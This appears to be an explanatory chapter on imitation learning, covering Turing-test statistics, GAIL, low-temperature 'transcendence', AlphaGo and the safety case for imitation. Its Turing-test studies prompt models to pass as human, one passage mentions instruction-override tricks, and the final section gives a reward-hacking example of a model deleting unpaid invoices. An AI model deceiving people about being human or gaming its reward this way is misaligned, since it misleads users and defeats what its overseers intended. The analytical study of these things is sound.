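Suppose a judge's true accuracy is 1/2 + *ε*. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the chance that a test detects this. Adapting it to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and requiring an 80% chance of detection, gives the number of judgements needed:

$$n=\left(\frac{\tfrac12(1.96)+0.84\sqrt{\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2}}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

For an accuracy of 60%, *ε* is 0.1 and *n* is about 194. Halving the distance from chance roughly quadruples the number.

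| True accuracy | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

The judgements have to be independent. Two hundred answers from ten judges contain less information than 200 answers from 200 judges, because a judge who misses a clue once will probably miss it again.

Wellyanto and colleagues ran a small test called the Personal Imitation Game, in which an interrogator chats with someone they know and with an impersonator, then guesses which is which. When groups of three friends played all the roles, interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds. Those who guessed wrong still reported 72% confidence on average.

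The team then built a system to impersonate the lead author. It gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a personality profile, an autobiography and relevant excerpts from an archive of 434,085 messages. His friends and colleagues picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, interrogators chose between the system and a human friend impersonating him, and they picked the system in seven.

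Neither result differs significantly from chance, but a score of 13 out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Interrogators needed at least 15 correct answers for a significant result, which they would get only 13% of the time if their true accuracy were 60%. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that their study could detect only large effects, and they treat both results as suggestive.

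A team that wants to show that its model resembles the human should decide in advance how accurately judges could tell the two apart before it would reject that claim, and make the test large enough to rule out higher accuracy. For example, if judges get half of 385 independent answers right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 55%. That is good evidence that those judges can't do much better than chance with samples of that length, although other judges might.

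### The three-party Turing test

The best-known discriminator test uses a person as the judge. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In the standard version, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine, then decides which is the human.

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) began with a simpler version, in which the interrogator talked to one witness and judged whether it was human. The best GPT-4 prompt passed in 49.7% of games, but this did not mean that GPT-4 was indistinguishable from a person, because real people passed in 66%. In the three-party version, the interrogator knows that exactly one witness is human and can compare the two directly.

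For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each person played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators saw their conversations with the human and the machine side by side and had five minutes to decide which was the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

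The language models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt contained instructions to convince the interrogator that the model was human, along with background such as recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

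| Machine | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen conclude that GPT-4.5 and Llama pass when given the persona prompt, because interrogators could not reliably identify the human. The evidence for Llama is weaker among the undergraduates, who played only 108 games against it. By the formula above, a test of that size has about a 55% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 60%.

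Interrogators correctly distinguished the human from ELIZA 77% of the time, well above chance, so they were not simply guessing. But ELIZA is a very crude program, and a trained classifier would probably recognise its messages almost every time. Interrogators who mistook it for the human in nearly a quarter of games could easily miss subtler differences.

GPT-4.5 was also distinguishable from a person, although interrogators misread the difference. If nobody could tell the two apart, interrogators would judge the model to be the human half the time. They did so 73% of the time, so someone who reversed all their answers would have been right 73% of the time.

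Jones and Bergen recognise this problem and reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so some real people would beat most others in the same contest. That is a good defence of the model's ability to convince people, but it doesn't show that the model's conversations resemble those of the people it competed with.

#### What the interrogators relied on

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their decisions were most often about linguistic style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%).

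Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a standard trick for getting a model to ignore its instructions. Few did either, and those who did may have been better judges whatever strategy they used. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on a great deal of text about experiences such as being in love, so they can answer questions about them convincingly.

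A witness's ignorance was one of the better clues, since the human was often the one who didn't know something. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI. They compared each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that idea can be wrong or out of date.

#### What the persona prompt changes

Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt because it did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The win rates come from new games, so this choice did not inflate them. But the win rates measure how well a selected combination of model and prompt can do, not how human a language model seems by default.

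In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires. The researchers had given them instructions for this. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the result, because every AI system needs some kind of instruction and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. Their argument is convincing if the question is whether a language model can pass as human.

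The persona is a bigger problem if the test is meant to show whether the model writes like people in general, because the model plays the same character in every game. Suppose one participant in 20 writes like an introverted, slang-using young person, and the model imitates that type perfectly. If half the conversations were with the model, a judge who knew this could label every conversation of that type "model" and the rest "human", and be right 97.5% of the time. The interrogators had little chance to learn the pattern because each met the persona in only two games, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right.

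The human witnesses also had no persona to play. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. Repeating the experiment with coached human witnesses would show how much of the 73% comes from the persona.

#### Longer games and other formats

Five minutes is a short sample, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona prompt, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and Llama in 56%. They chose ELIZA in 17%.

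The conversations contained nearly three times as many messages, but interrogators still did no better than chance against the language models. This makes time pressure a less likely explanation for the first result. There may still be a detectable difference between the models and humans, because extra messages help only a judge who knows what to look for.

*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) tested group discussions instead of one-to-one chats. Participants picked out the human discussion 61% of the time, and their success depended on which model had written the other one. The length of the discussion again had no significant effect.

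Interrogators did much better in two other three-party tests cited by Jones and Bergen, detecting older language models more than 90% of the time. A Turing test result therefore applies to a particular model, prompt and group of judges.

### Using the discriminator to train the model

Trying several prompts and keeping the one that fools the most people is a slow way to train against a discriminator. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) automated this process by using a classifier as the judge. Their method, GAIL, repeats three steps.

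1. The policy acts, and the software logs each situation it reaches and the action it takes there.
2. The discriminator trains on these pairs and the demonstrators' pairs. It learns *D*(*s*, *a*), the probability that a pair came from the policy.
3. The policy takes a reinforcement learning step, with log *D*(*s*, *a*) as the cost of each action. The more a pair looks like the policy's own work, the higher its cost.

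Suppose the policy plays A, B and C 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, while people play them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. An ideal discriminator gives A a 57% chance of coming from the policy (0.8 ÷ 1.4) and gives B and C 33% each. The costs are −0.56 for A and −1.10 for B and C, so training makes B and C more likely. When the policy reaches 60/30/10, every move has a *D* of 50% and the same cost, so training no longer favors any move.

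#### What GAIL matches

Behaviour cloning could also have learned those three frequencies. The methods differ when the policy's actions affect what happens next. Behaviour cloning fits the demonstrators' actions only in situations that the demonstrators reached. GAIL also tries to make the policy reach the same situations equally often. It does this by matching the occupancy measure,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

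which is how often the policy reaches situation *s* and takes action *a* there. The factor *γ*, a number below 1, gives less weight to later steps.

If a driving model drifts onto the grass beside the road, where no driver in the records went, GAIL's discriminator soon learns that state-action pairs on the grass come only from the model. The penalty for those pairs rises, and reinforcement learning makes the steering that led there less likely.

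*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the full objective in a compact form:

$$\min_\pi\; D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_{E})-\lambda H(\pi)$$

Here *ρ<sub>E</sub>* is the demonstrators' occupancy measure. *D*<sub>JS</sub>, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the distance between the two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. *H* measures how random the policy is, and *λ* sets how much to reward randomness. Ho and Ermon set *λ* to zero in all but one of their tasks.

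The discriminator classifies one situation-decision pair at a time, so GAIL can still produce a mixture of two clerks' behavior, because the mixture has the same pairs as their pooled records. The discriminator could detect the mixture if each situation included the clerk's earlier decisions, or if the discriminator classified whole sessions.

#### Results and costs

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure walk. They scored each policy on a scale where random actions get 0 and the demonstrator gets 1. On the humanoid task, GAIL equalled the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never passed 0.6. On the Reacher task, behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

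The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which are probably more consistent than people. The scale is also a task score, so it doesn't show whether the humanoid walked the same way as its demonstrator. The experiments are good evidence that GAIL can learn a skill from few demonstrations, but they barely test how well it reproduces human behaviour.

GAIL needs few demonstrations, but its policy needs a lot of practice in the simulation, about as much as the demonstrators needed to learn from the true reward. Ho and Ermon suggest speeding up training by starting from a policy trained by behaviour cloning, which needs no practice. An invoice model trained with GAIL would need a realistic copy of the accounts system to practise in.

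Training can also be unstable, because each network's target changes whenever the other one learns. If the discriminator gets too far ahead, it gives every pair from the policy a *D* close to 1. All the costs are then close to zero, so they don't indicate which actions would be an improvement. If the discriminator lags behind, the policy may play B too often, overcorrect towards A when the discriminator catches up, and keep oscillating around the human frequencies.

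Noise makes this worse, since the software estimates each action's effect from a limited number of runs. For this reason, Ho and Ermon limit how far the policy can change in one step. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that many later methods are variations on GAIL designed to overcome its known problems.

#### Adversarial training for written answers

The same scheme suits written answers. A language model can practise by writing, so it often needs no simulator, and the discriminator can read the whole answer instead of one word at a time. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes this set-up for a model that answers questions. The main advantage of the set-up is that a discriminator can check the result. If people always solve a certain kind of Sudoku, a wrong solution immediately shows that the model wrote it, whereas a poor log-likelihood is hard to interpret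 by itself. The scheme doesn't train the model to remove differences that the discriminator can't detect.

Developers could make the persona prompt unnecessary by training language models to be more human-like. Jones and Bergen cite 2026 work by Hasan and colleagues as a sign that this is possible.

A team that trains a policy against a discriminator should test the policy with a different one. The policy has learned to fool the first discriminator, so 50% accuracy from that discriminator shows only that the training succeeded. The team should train the new discriminator on fresh outputs from the finished policy, preferably using longer samples than the first one was given.

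## Whether a model trained on human records can exceed the humans

If no discriminator can tell a model from its demonstrators, the model is exactly as good at the task as they are. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note in their survey that imitation learning is not generally meant to outperform the demonstrator, and that methods which do so add another mechanism. That mechanism can be very small. Some chess models have outplayed everyone in their training records after a change in how they pick a move from the probabilities they learned.

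### Why the average can't beat the best demonstrator

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that imitation has a limit when a randomly chosen demonstrator supplies the action in each situation. The best-fitting model π̂ is the average of the demonstrators' policies, as with the two clerks earlier. With *k* equally likely demonstrators, each policy π<sub>i</sub> has a weight of 1/*k*.

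Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and let *R*(π) be a policy's expected reward over the test situations. Then

$$R(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_s\sum_a \hat\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_s\sum_a \pi_i(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(\pi_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(\pi_i)$$

The first step is the definition of expected reward. The second substitutes the average policy and swaps the order of the sums, which leaves each demonstrator's expected reward inside the outer sum. The model's expected reward is therefore the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards, so it can't exceed that of the best demonstrator.

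If three clerks decide 60%, 75% and 90% of invoices correctly, the model gets 75% right, 15 points worse than the best clerk. More records or a larger network won't help, because the proof already assumes a perfect fit.

The proof assumes that the model samples actions at the frequencies it learned, that each record is equally likely to come from any demonstrator, and that performance is scored one decision at a time. In a task with several steps, a model that switches between imitating different demonstrators can reach situations that none of them would, and it may perform better or worse than the best of them.

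### A better action counts as a miss

A model could exceed its demonstrators without the match rate showing it. Suppose a clerk makes the wrong decision on 10% of invoices. A model that is always right matches her on 90% of invoices, but so does a model that repeats all her mistakes and adds as many of its own, which makes it wrong on 20%. To match her on every invoice, a model would have to make all her mistakes and no others.

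If a model chooses a better action than the human's on a share *b* of the records, its match rate can't exceed 1 − *b*. Superhuman chess engines, for example, fail to match some human moves because they choose better ones.

The training loss has the same limitation. If no demonstrator takes the best action, the model that fits the records best gives that action a probability of zero. To detect whether a model outperforms the demonstrators, researchers need a task score that doesn't treat the human's action as the right answer.

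### Low temperature as a majority vote

A team can change how a trained model picks its actions without retraining it. The usual formula for sampling at temperature *τ* is

$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.25, the 60/30/10 chess model plays A 94% of the time, and near zero it always plays A. If the model has learned how often the demonstrators chose each move, always playing the most common one amounts to a vote among them.

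The result depends on whether the majority is right:

| The only move that pays | Players' average score | Score of the model that always plays A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 |

A model that scores 1.00 may only equal the best player. If everyone picks at random with these probabilities, nobody averages more than 0.60 and the model beats them all. If 60% of players always choose A, each of them also scores 1.00 in this position, so the model only equals them. It can still beat them overall if, in other positions, they make mistakes and the other players outvote them.

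Suppose three clerks each always mishandle a different kind of invoice. If the three kinds are equally common, every clerk is right two-thirds of the time. Two of the three clerks handle each kind correctly, so a low-temperature model is always right. If all three mishandle the same kind, the model does too.

The correct action doesn't even need a majority. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts who each usually choose a wrong action, but not the same one. If each expert chooses the correct action 40% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time, the correct action makes up 40% of their pooled records and each wrong action makes up 30%. A low-temperature model trained on those records always picks the correct action, although both experts are usually wrong.

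A model can exceed the human it learned from even if all its training records come from one person. For example, a chess player might choose the best move 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random from 20 legal moves, including the best one. Her records then give the best move a probability of 71.5% and every other move 1.5%, so a model that learns these probabilities avoids all her mistakes when its temperature is lowered to zero. This works because her mistakes are spread over many moves. If she fell for the same trap every time, that mistake would be the most likely move in her records, and the model would repeat it.

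Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature beats every demonstrator exactly when always taking the most probable action does.

### Chess models that outplayed their players

Zhang and colleagues tested this on transformers, the type of network used in most language models. They trained each one on Lichess games from 2023, excluding players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The models received each game as text, one character at a time, and never received the board, so they had to learn the rules of chess from the text.

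The team then played each model against three levels of Stockfish, 100 games per level. They had already estimated those levels' ratings from several hundred games against Maia bots on Lichess. A model lost the game if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, roughly 500 and 200 points above the strongest players in their training records. At a temperature of 1, neither model exceeded those players, which is what the averaging proof would suggest. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its players even at a low temperature.

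To find out where the extra strength came from, the team took 100 games that the first model had played at a temperature of 0.001. For each move, they sampled 100 alternatives at a higher temperature and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each one.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Moves that were Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
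| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

Lowering the temperature gained only about 2 percentage points per move on average, and most of that came from a small number of positions with much larger gains. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways. The vote removes these blunders, and avoiding just one can decide a game.

#### Why the third model didn't improve

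Zhang and colleagues think the games of players rated up to 1500 were not diverse enough. To measure diversity, they divided the entropy of the moves people chose in a position by the highest entropy possible with that number of legal moves. A score of 0 means everyone played the same move, and 1 means all legal moves were equally common. The average score fell as the players' maximum rating rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

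They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. Voting can remove errors that players make independently, but it can't add an idea that nearly all of them lack.

The explanation is plausible, but the chess evidence for it is weak. Entropy can be high because players make different blunders or because they have several good moves to choose from. The team could measure it only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. The three sets of players differed in skill as well as diversity.

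The network itself may also have been the limit. The first two models learned from players of different strength but reached about the same rating, which may be the highest a network with 50 million parameters can reach without a board. Training a larger network on the same games would help settle this.

A simulation by Zhang and colleagues gives cleaner evidence that diversity helps, because they could change the amount of noise while keeping everything else the same. They had five artificial experts label examples using noisy versions of a correct rule, then trained one model on all the labels. The model beat the best expert when the experts' errors were diverse and the temperature was low.

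Low temperature also improved the answers of several language models on a reading test. That test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, so it shows that reducing noise helps but not that the models exceeded those people. Zhang and colleagues likewise say their chess results are no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

### Choosing and combining what different people know

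Many people share the same misconceptions, so their mistakes are not independent. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the voting effect skill denoising and describe two other ways a model can exceed its demonstrators, neither of which relies on independent errors.

They tested all three with invented facts, so no model could have learned the answers in pretraining. They took the structure of a real database and replaced its names with fictional ones. This gave about 25,000 people, places and things connected by 54,500 facts, such as who heads a fictional country's government. Simulated experts, who each believed some true facts and some false ones, wrote short paragraphs about them. The team then trained a language model on the paragraphs and counted how many of the true facts it could complete.

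#### Denoising

In the denoising test, each expert was right about a fixed share of the facts. With 100 experts who each knew 20%, the trained model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but stayed close to the experts' 20% at a temperature of 1.

A vote picks the right answer here even though most experts are wrong about any given fact, because about 20 of the 100 agree on the truth while the other 80 name many different people or places. The gain would be much smaller if 30 of those 80 had read the same false story.

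#### Selection

Skill selection relies on people writing more about what they know. A lawyer probably writes more about law than a cryptographer does, so text about law mostly reflects the lawyer's knowledge. This violates the proof's assumption that every demonstrator is equally likely to supply every record, so a model can outperform all of them even at a temperature of 1.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer take a test with equal numbers of questions about law and cryptography. Each gets 90% of the questions in their own subject right and 30% of the others, so each scores 60%. If they write equally often about both subjects, a model that samples from what it learned from their writing also scores 60%. If each instead writes 90% of the text about their own subject, the model scores 84% on both subjects (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3).

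Abreu and colleagues derive a condition for two experts, *a* and *b*. If *r<sub>a</sub>*(*s*) is how well expert *a* does in situation *s*, and *g<sub>a</sub>*(*s*) is the share of that situation's records that *a* supplied, then the model can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\big(r_a(s)-r_b(s)\big)\big(g_a(s)-g_b(s)\big)\Big]>0$$

Whoever does better in a situation must also tend to supply more of its records. In the example, the value is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at both subjects and wrote most of the text about both, the value would still be positive, but the model would do worse than the lawyer.

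In the experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of all the facts. A setting *α* controlled how closely they kept to their own subjects. At *α* = 0.9, an expert who knew everything about a subject included all of its facts, and one who knew nothing included each fact with 10% probability. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it improved as *α* rose.

The experiment's conditions were favourable. Abreu and colleagues tested only values of *α* from 0.8 to 1, but people often write confidently about things they don't understand. The experts' errors also appear to have been random, so voting may have produced some of the gain. The experiment therefore didn't test the misconceptions that selection is supposed to overcome.

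Selection could still matter for records of office work. If the best clerk handles the difficult invoices, the model learns to handle them from that clerk and learns the routine ones from the other clerks.

#### Generalisation

In skill generalisation, the model answers a question that none of the experts could. One expert might know who wrote a film, and another might know which award that writer won. A model trained on both could name the award won by the film's writer.

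Abreu and colleagues taught a language model with one billion parameters the separate facts, along with up to 80,000 two-step facts whose halves both came from the same expert's area. They then tested the model on questions whose halves came from different experts.

The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rephrasing the single facts in several ways raised this to 37%. The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so most of its failures came from not combining them. When it wrote down the intermediate answer first, such as the writer's name, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this makes the problem one of selection again, because some expert knew each step.

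They also explain why a network might learn to combine facts at all. Memorising every two-step example takes |*D*| entries, where *D* is the set of examples. Storing only the single facts *F* and a rule for combining them takes at most |*F*| + *κ*, where *κ* is the cost of the rule. A learner that prefers the most compact solution therefore learns the rule once

$$|D|\;\ge\;|F|+\kappa$$

Storing the 54,500 single facts and the rule takes less space than storing the 80,000 examples, as long as the rule takes fewer than 25,500 entries. The model still failed on about two-thirds of the questions, which suggests that real networks don't reliably find the most compact solution.

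Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out skill discovery. In all three experiments, somebody already knew every fact that the model needed.

### Predicting people can be harder than being one

The averaging proof limits a model's task score, but not the ability the model needs to make its predictions. Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what people write can demand more intelligence than writing it.

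One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list of numbers, each the product of two primes and followed by those primes. Suppose the writer picked 83 and 97, multiplied them and wrote "8051, 83, 97". The model reads 8051 first, so to predict the rest it has to find the factors, which is much harder than multiplying. With very large primes this becomes practically impossible, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPTs to manage it, but he points out that the training loss would still reward a model that could. The factors follow from the product, so the entropy term in the earlier split of the loss is zero, and a better model could remove all the remaining loss.

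Predicting ordinary text can also be harder than writing it. A scientific paper reports results that its authors didn't know before the experiment. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict at once. Predicting which mistake a person will make may take more knowledge than avoiding it.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with training against a discriminator. A model trained that way could pick two primes, multiply them and write the product before the primes. The text would pass the discriminator, although the model had never factorised anything.

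#### What the argument shows about behaviour

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post largely accept that the loss keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. Some object to his conclusion that GPTs are predictors and probably don't think as people do. A training task can reward an ability that the network never acquires, and the task doesn't determine how the network works inside. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar distinction and argues that people are also predictors on one level, since they predict what they will sense next.

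One commenter adds that human performance is not the upper limit on many tasks, including the ordinary tasks of human life, which everyone could do better. This weakens the comparison between predicting a human and being one, but it does not affect the narrower claim about the loss.

Even if a model becomes superhuman at prediction, its actions may not show it. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who reproduces her character's errors without being as error-prone herself. In the 60/30/10 position, a perfect predictor that samples from its predictions plays exactly as people do and earns their average score. An observer who saw only its moves couldn't tell whether it could identify the best one.

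In the list of primes, though, a model that completed "8051" with its factors would be doing something that few readers could do in their heads. This doesn't contradict the averaging proof, because the writer knew the factors before writing the product and so gets every line right. The model could at best equal that.

Records made with hindsight can teach a model to do better than people who lack that hindsight. Suppose a hospital files each scan with the diagnosis that a later biopsy confirmed. A model trained to predict that diagnosis from the scan could become more accurate than any doctor who sees only the scan. But it would have learned from the biopsy results, so its success would not show that a model can exceed doctors just by copying their decisions.

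### AlphaGo: human records, then self-play

A team can also train the model on the results of its own actions. DeepMind began training its Go program AlphaGo with behaviour cloning (Silver, 2016). The policy network learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong players on an internet server. It predicted 57.0% of the human moves in the test set, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025).

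The network played worse than the people it copied. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) puts it at about amateur 3 dan, while the players in the records ranked from 6 to 9 dan (a higher number means a stronger player). One likely reason is that strong players look many moves ahead, while the network chose each move without search.

DeepMind then made a copy of the network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. A win earned +1 and a loss −1, and training raised the probability of moves that led to wins. This stage took one day and 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). The new network beat the human-trained one in 80% of games, a lead of about 240 points under the usual Elo formula. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source Go program. *Learning to Play* reports that a network based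 on supervised learning alone won 11% of its games against Pachi.

#### Why a reward removes the limit

Return to the 60/30/10 position and suppose that only C pays. Behaviour cloning keeps C at 10%, and lowering the temperature makes it disappear. Reinforcement learning instead changes the score of each action, on average, in proportion to

$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big)$$

where *r̄* is the policy's average reward, here 0.1. The change is +0.09 for C, −0.06 for A and −0.03 for B. Training therefore moves the policy towards C, although 90% of people play something else. As the policy plays C more often, *r̄* rises, and the changes shrink to zero when it always plays C.

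The formula also shows why human records are useful at the start. The push towards C is proportional to how often the policy already plays it. If 10% of people play C, a policy trained on their records plays it often enough for training to reinforce it when it is rewarded. If nobody plays C and the policy plays it one time in a million, it would take about a million attempts for C to come up once.

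AlphaGo kept using its human-trained network after self-play. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* explains that the finished program combined it with a look-ahead search and a value network, which estimated who would win from a position. The value network had learned from 30 million self-play positions. *Learning to Play* relays the suggestion that the human-trained network chooses from a wider range of good moves, while the self-play network always picks the best one. A wider range may be more useful to a search, which can check each move.

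Go programs did not need human records. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, needed only the rules, as *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. It generated its own games, and a new version replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of the games between them. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) credits it with superhuman play without human data.

Go is unusually well suited to this because a computer can easily play millions of games and the rules determine who won. No such rule determines whether an analyst's report is good, and a company can't pay a million invoices incorrectly so that a model can learn from the mistakes.

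The leading language models of 2026 have also had reinforcement learning, so their results are not evidence that imitation alone can exceed people.

### Rewards for exploring

AlphaGo's training needed to know who had won. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, try to exceed the demonstrator without using the task score in training. Their method, ILDE, rewards three things:

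1. actions that a discriminator takes for the demonstrator's, as in GAIL;
2. transitions that a model trained on the demonstration fails to predict, which the team calls curiosity;
3. situations unlike the others the policy has recently reached.

The researchers tested the method on six Atari games. The only demonstration for each game was a tenth of a trained program's play before it lost its first life. The table shows the average score after training, with the demonstrator's score set to 1.

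| What training rewarded | Score relative to the demonstrator |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.37 |
| Imitation and unfamiliar situations | 0.64 |
| Imitation and curiosity | 3.50 |
| Curiosity and unfamiliar situations | 4.71 |
| All three | 5.33 |

Imitation contributed little to the improvement. The policy scored 4.71 without any reward for resembling the demonstrator, and curiosity made by far the largest difference. The demonstration still had some influence because it determined which transitions counted as surprising.

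The results also varied widely around the average of 5.33. The policy scored 11 times as much as the demonstrator in Q*bert but only 13% more in StarGunner, where the standard deviation across ten runs was larger than the average score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the task rewarding novelty. In many Atari games, a player who keeps reaching new situations is surviving and scoring points. A policy that paid invoices under the same rewards might seek out unusual payments.

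Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, use the game's real score as well as demonstrations. Their method, DIIQN, receives only the sequence of situations a demonstrator went through and infers the actions by exploring. It then combines two losses:

$$L=\Phi\,L_{\text{demonstrator}}+(1-\Phi)\,L_{\text{own experience}}$$

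The weight Φ depends partly on whether the demonstrator's action looks better than the policy's own. In Space Invaders, Φ rose during the first 1.5 million training steps, stayed high for another million and fell almost to zero by the end of the 5 million steps. The policy stopped relying on the demonstrators once it outperformed them.

The demonstrators were programs whose training the team had stopped early. In Space Invaders they scored 95, while DIIQN scored 115 with 15,000 recorded transitions, 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000. More records of mediocre play therefore increased DIIQN's lead over the mediocre players. In the three games where the team compared DIIQN with imitation-only methods, none of those methods outscored the demonstrators.

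In four of five games, DIIQN also scored 24 to 130% higher than the same kind of reinforcement learning without demonstrations. In the fifth, Freeway, the policy learned just as well without them. The game score let the policy surpass the demonstrators, and the demonstrations mostly made learning faster. But both 2025 methods learned from trained programs rather than people, so AlphaGo is more direct evidence that a policy can start from human records and then surpass its human-trained version.

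## What resemblance to humans shows about safety

AlphaGo could train on wins and losses because winning was all that DeepMind wanted from it. A score for office work usually leaves out something the company wants. If a company rewards a model for having few unpaid invoices at the end of the month, the model could get a perfect score by deleting them. A model that only copied the company's clerks would almost never do this, because the clerks in the records don't.

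Resemblance to humans is the main safety argument for imitation. Christiano's *Against mimicry* describes a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Such a system wouldn't scheme to take over the world unless its user would. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) suggest a similar target, which is to do what a trusted person would have done after some time to think. They argue that a system that met this target would do no worse than the trusted person would with the same capabilities.

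The argument needs a very close copy. Let *p* be the probability that a person causes some harmful event during a whole run of a task, and *q* the probability that the model does. If TV is the total variation distance between the model's runs and the person's, then

$$q \;\le\; p + \mathrm{TV}$$

If people never cause a particular harmful event, a model whose total variation (TV) distance from human behavior is 0.01 could still cause it in 1% of runs. At that distance, even the best possible judge would correctly tell whether a run came from the model or a person only 50.5% of the time, so a model can pass almost any discriminator test and still be too dangerous to use.

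Having the model ask for help when it is unsure can give a stronger guarantee. Cohen and Hutter (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a learner that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and assigns the leftover probability to asking the demonstrator. (This is Michael Cohen, not the Cohen who studied fund managers.) For example, if two models fit a clerk's records about equally well, the learner takes the lower of their two probabilities for each action.

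| Action | First model | Second model | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Query | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| Reject | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Ask the clerk | – | – | 25% |

If either model is right, the learner never takes an action by itself more often than the clerk would. Cohen and Hutter prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability is also limited with the learner in charge, even if the learner starts with no knowledge. The guarantee requires someone to be available to answer and one of the candidate models to be accurate. An exact version would also be impractical for anything as large as a language model.

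### The problem of robust human imitation

Taylor and colleagues ask whether there is a measurable objective that always gives a better score to a better imitation. They describe a system that receives questions *x* and has a large set of past questions with one person's answers, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x<sub>n</sub>*, *y<sub>n</sub>*). The problem is to train the system with some statistical guarantee that it will eventually give good answers reliably.

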